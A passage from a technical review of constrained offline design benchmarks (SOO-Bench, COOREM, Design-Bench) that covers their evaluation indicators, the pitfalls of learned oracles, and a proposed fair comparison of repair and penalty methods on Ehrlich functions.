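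### Constrained tasks with fixed data

In the LLOME experiment, the methods could correct their models with new evaluations after each round. *SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests optimisers that have only a fixed dataset. Eight of its 14 tasks have constraints. Three of these are space missions in which the spacecraft must not pass too close to a planet, and five are industrial design problems, such as minimising the cost of a welded beam. In each task, an exact formula or simulator scores the final designs.

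Researchers can set how much of the data to remove. In the main experiments, Qian and colleagues removed the best quarter and the worst quarter of the designs, so that an optimiser had to improve on mediocre examples. In the constrained tasks, 40% of the designs were feasible.

A designer without access to the true objective cannot tell when to stop, so the benchmark evaluates the whole search. The optimality indicator divides the average true score over all steps by the score of the best design in the dataset. The stability indicator divides the same average by the highest score the search reached. If the best design in the dataset scores 10, and a search averages 12 and peaks at 15, the indicators are 1.2 and 0.8. The combined indicator is their harmonic mean, 0.96. These indicators can show that a search deteriorates, but not whether exploitation or constraint violations caused the decline,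 because they do not use the proxy score.

Extreme values for failures can also dominate the averages. If one of the 150 steps in the example scored minus one million, the optimality indicator would drop from 1.2 to about −665. In the published results for the asteroid mission, both evolutionary methods have a combined indicator of about −3.6 million, which shows little except that they failed.

Of the four methods tested on the three space missions, only one achieved a final score clearly better than the dataset's best, and only on one mission. That method, CARCOO, raised the asteroid score from about 36,000 to 111,000, with wide variation between runs. It matched the dataset's best design on the first mission to Saturn and did worse on the second. The other three methods, including one based on penalties and one on feasible-first ranking, scored below the dataset's best on all three missions.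 Qian and colleagues conclude that standard constraint handling may not transfer well to complex offline tasks.

*Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses the benchmark but doesn't test constraints, since it selected only four of the unconstrained missions.

*Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared more constraint-handling methods on five of the same tasks. Its method, COOREM, trains one model to detect designs far from the data and another to detect infeasible ones. The search turns back when a design is far from the data, and takes larger steps when a design is close to it but infeasible.

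The table shows results for three of the design problems, averaged over ten runs. Scores are costs or weights with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Method | Three-bar truss | Process synthesis | Welded beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible design in the data | −265.9 | −3.20 | −7.08 |
| Fixed penalty | −273.7 | −2.82 | −8.83 |
| Adaptive penalty | −272.4 | −2.29 | −8.72 |
| Feasible-first ranking | −281.0 | −2.50 | −9.40 |
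| COOREM | −264.7 | −2.09 | −2.93 |

The adaptive penalty did slightly better than the fixed one on all three problems, but neither the two penalties nor feasible-first ranking improved on the dataset for the truss or the beam. On the two Saturn missions, none of these three methods found a feasible design. COOREM did, but on the first mission its design scored −12.9, compared with −11.9 for the best design in the dataset.

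Zhu and colleagues gave each failure a cost of 10,000, which makes their version of the optimality indicator hard to use. On the first Saturn mission, the best cost in the data was 11.9, so a method that fails at every step gets an indicator of about 10,000/11.9 = 840, where lower is better. They report 835 for all the failing methods. If they had chosen 1,000 instead, the same designs would have had an indicator about a tenth as large.

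### Learned oracles

Exact formulas make evaluation easy, but they may not resemble the real task. Many benchmarks therefore use an oracle that is itself a model fitted to measurements. If the proxy and the oracle are fitted to the same measurements, they may make the same errors, in which case the evaluation will miss some of the exploitation.

Suppose the proxy's error is s + u and the oracle's is s + w, where s is the part they share. Their measured scores differ by u − w, because s cancels out. If s and u are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of the overestimate that selection produces comes from s on average, and comparing the scores does not detect that half. If s has four times the variance of u, the comparison misses 80% of the overestimate on average.

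Researchers can avoid this by letting the oracle label the proxy's training data, as Gao and colleagues did in the 2022 over-optimisation experiment. The oracle's score is then the true objective by definition, so the measured gap is exact. But the result may not carry over to real measurements, and an optimiser that finds the oracle's spurious optima will appear to succeed.

A learned oracle also scores designs that could not exist, so the evaluation needs a separate feasibility check, preferably one that does not rely on the oracle's training data.

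Physics simulators have a related problem. Stanton and colleagues point out that some give high scores to trivial solutions nobody wants, and that it is hard to know which constraints would stop an optimiser from exploiting a molecular simulator.

The most direct way to avoid scoring designs with a model is to measure every possible design. *Design-Bench* (2022), a collection of offline design tasks from biology, materials science and robotics, includes two DNA tasks measured this way, which SOO-Bench also uses. One covers all 65,536 sequences of eight letters, and the other covers all 1,048,576 sequences of ten. The measurements may still contain errors. These tasks also have no constraints, and measuring every sequence would be impossible for a protein of ordinary length.

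### A fair test of repair and penalties

To compare repair with penalties, researchers have to keep everything else the same. An experiment with Ehrlich functions could work as follows:

1. Generate many functions, and reserve some for tuning and the rest for the test.
2. For each function, draw feasible sequences, remove the best quarter, fit one proxy to the rest and leave it unchanged.
3. Run the same evolutionary search against that proxy three times: once discarding infeasible candidates, once penalising them, and once repairing and rescoring them.
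4. Give each method the same number of tuning trials and the same limits on proxy calls, checker calls and computing time.
5. Score the final sequences with the Ehrlich function, which no method may call during the search.

The experiment should cover several feasible fractions, since repair can help most when feasible outputs are rare. With 32 letters, sequences of length 32 and r forbidden successors for every letter, the feasible fraction is (1 − r/32)³¹, which is 37% for r = 1, 1.6% for r = 4 and about 0.01% for r = 8. The researchers should choose motifs that the strictest rule allows and then relax that rule, so that the maximum stays at 1 and the objective does not change between settings.

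Repair would let the proxy score many more feasible candidates than discarding, and choosing the top scorer from a larger pool inflates its proxy score more. The researchers should therefore compare the methods twice, once with equal total budgets and once with equal numbers of feasible candidates scored. The first comparison shows which method a designer should use. The second shows whether repair also makes proxy errors worse for other reasons, such as moving sequences into regions with little training data.

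Evaluators should also run every method with and without a safeguard against exploitation of the reward model, such as an ensemble, because adding the safeguard might change the best-performing method from a penalty to repair. In the first table of invented candidates, repair led to the best choice only after the designer subtracted an error margin.

Comparisons need enough repeated runs to detect a difference between methods. If the difference between two methods' results on the same function and proxy has a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting an average difference of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 32 pairs of runs. Researchers should report the whole distribution of results as well as the average, because some searches on Ehrlich functions reach the optimum while others make no progress.

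A test on Ehrlich functions would favour repair, because they come with an exact checker and an easy way to find the closest feasible sequence. A second task should have a constraint whose violations are hard to repair. It should use a learned checker during the search and an exact one for the final scores.

Several studies have parts of this design. Zhu and colleagues compare fixed penalties, adaptive penalties and feasible-first ranking on the same fixed data and score the results with the true function. They do not include repair, however. Each method also fits its own proxy, so differences between proxies may explain some of the results. SOO-Bench lets researchers vary the share of feasible designs in the dataset, but this differs from varying how often the search produces feasible designs.

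Wang's experiment with airline tickets compares repair with a soft penalty, using a learned score and known true preferences. But the methods choose from given sets of tickets, so the experiment does not test a search that can keep moving towards errors in the learned score. The reinforcement learning experiments by Krasowski and colleagues and by Markgraf and colleagues combine corrections with penalties during a search, but the rewards are known rather than learned.
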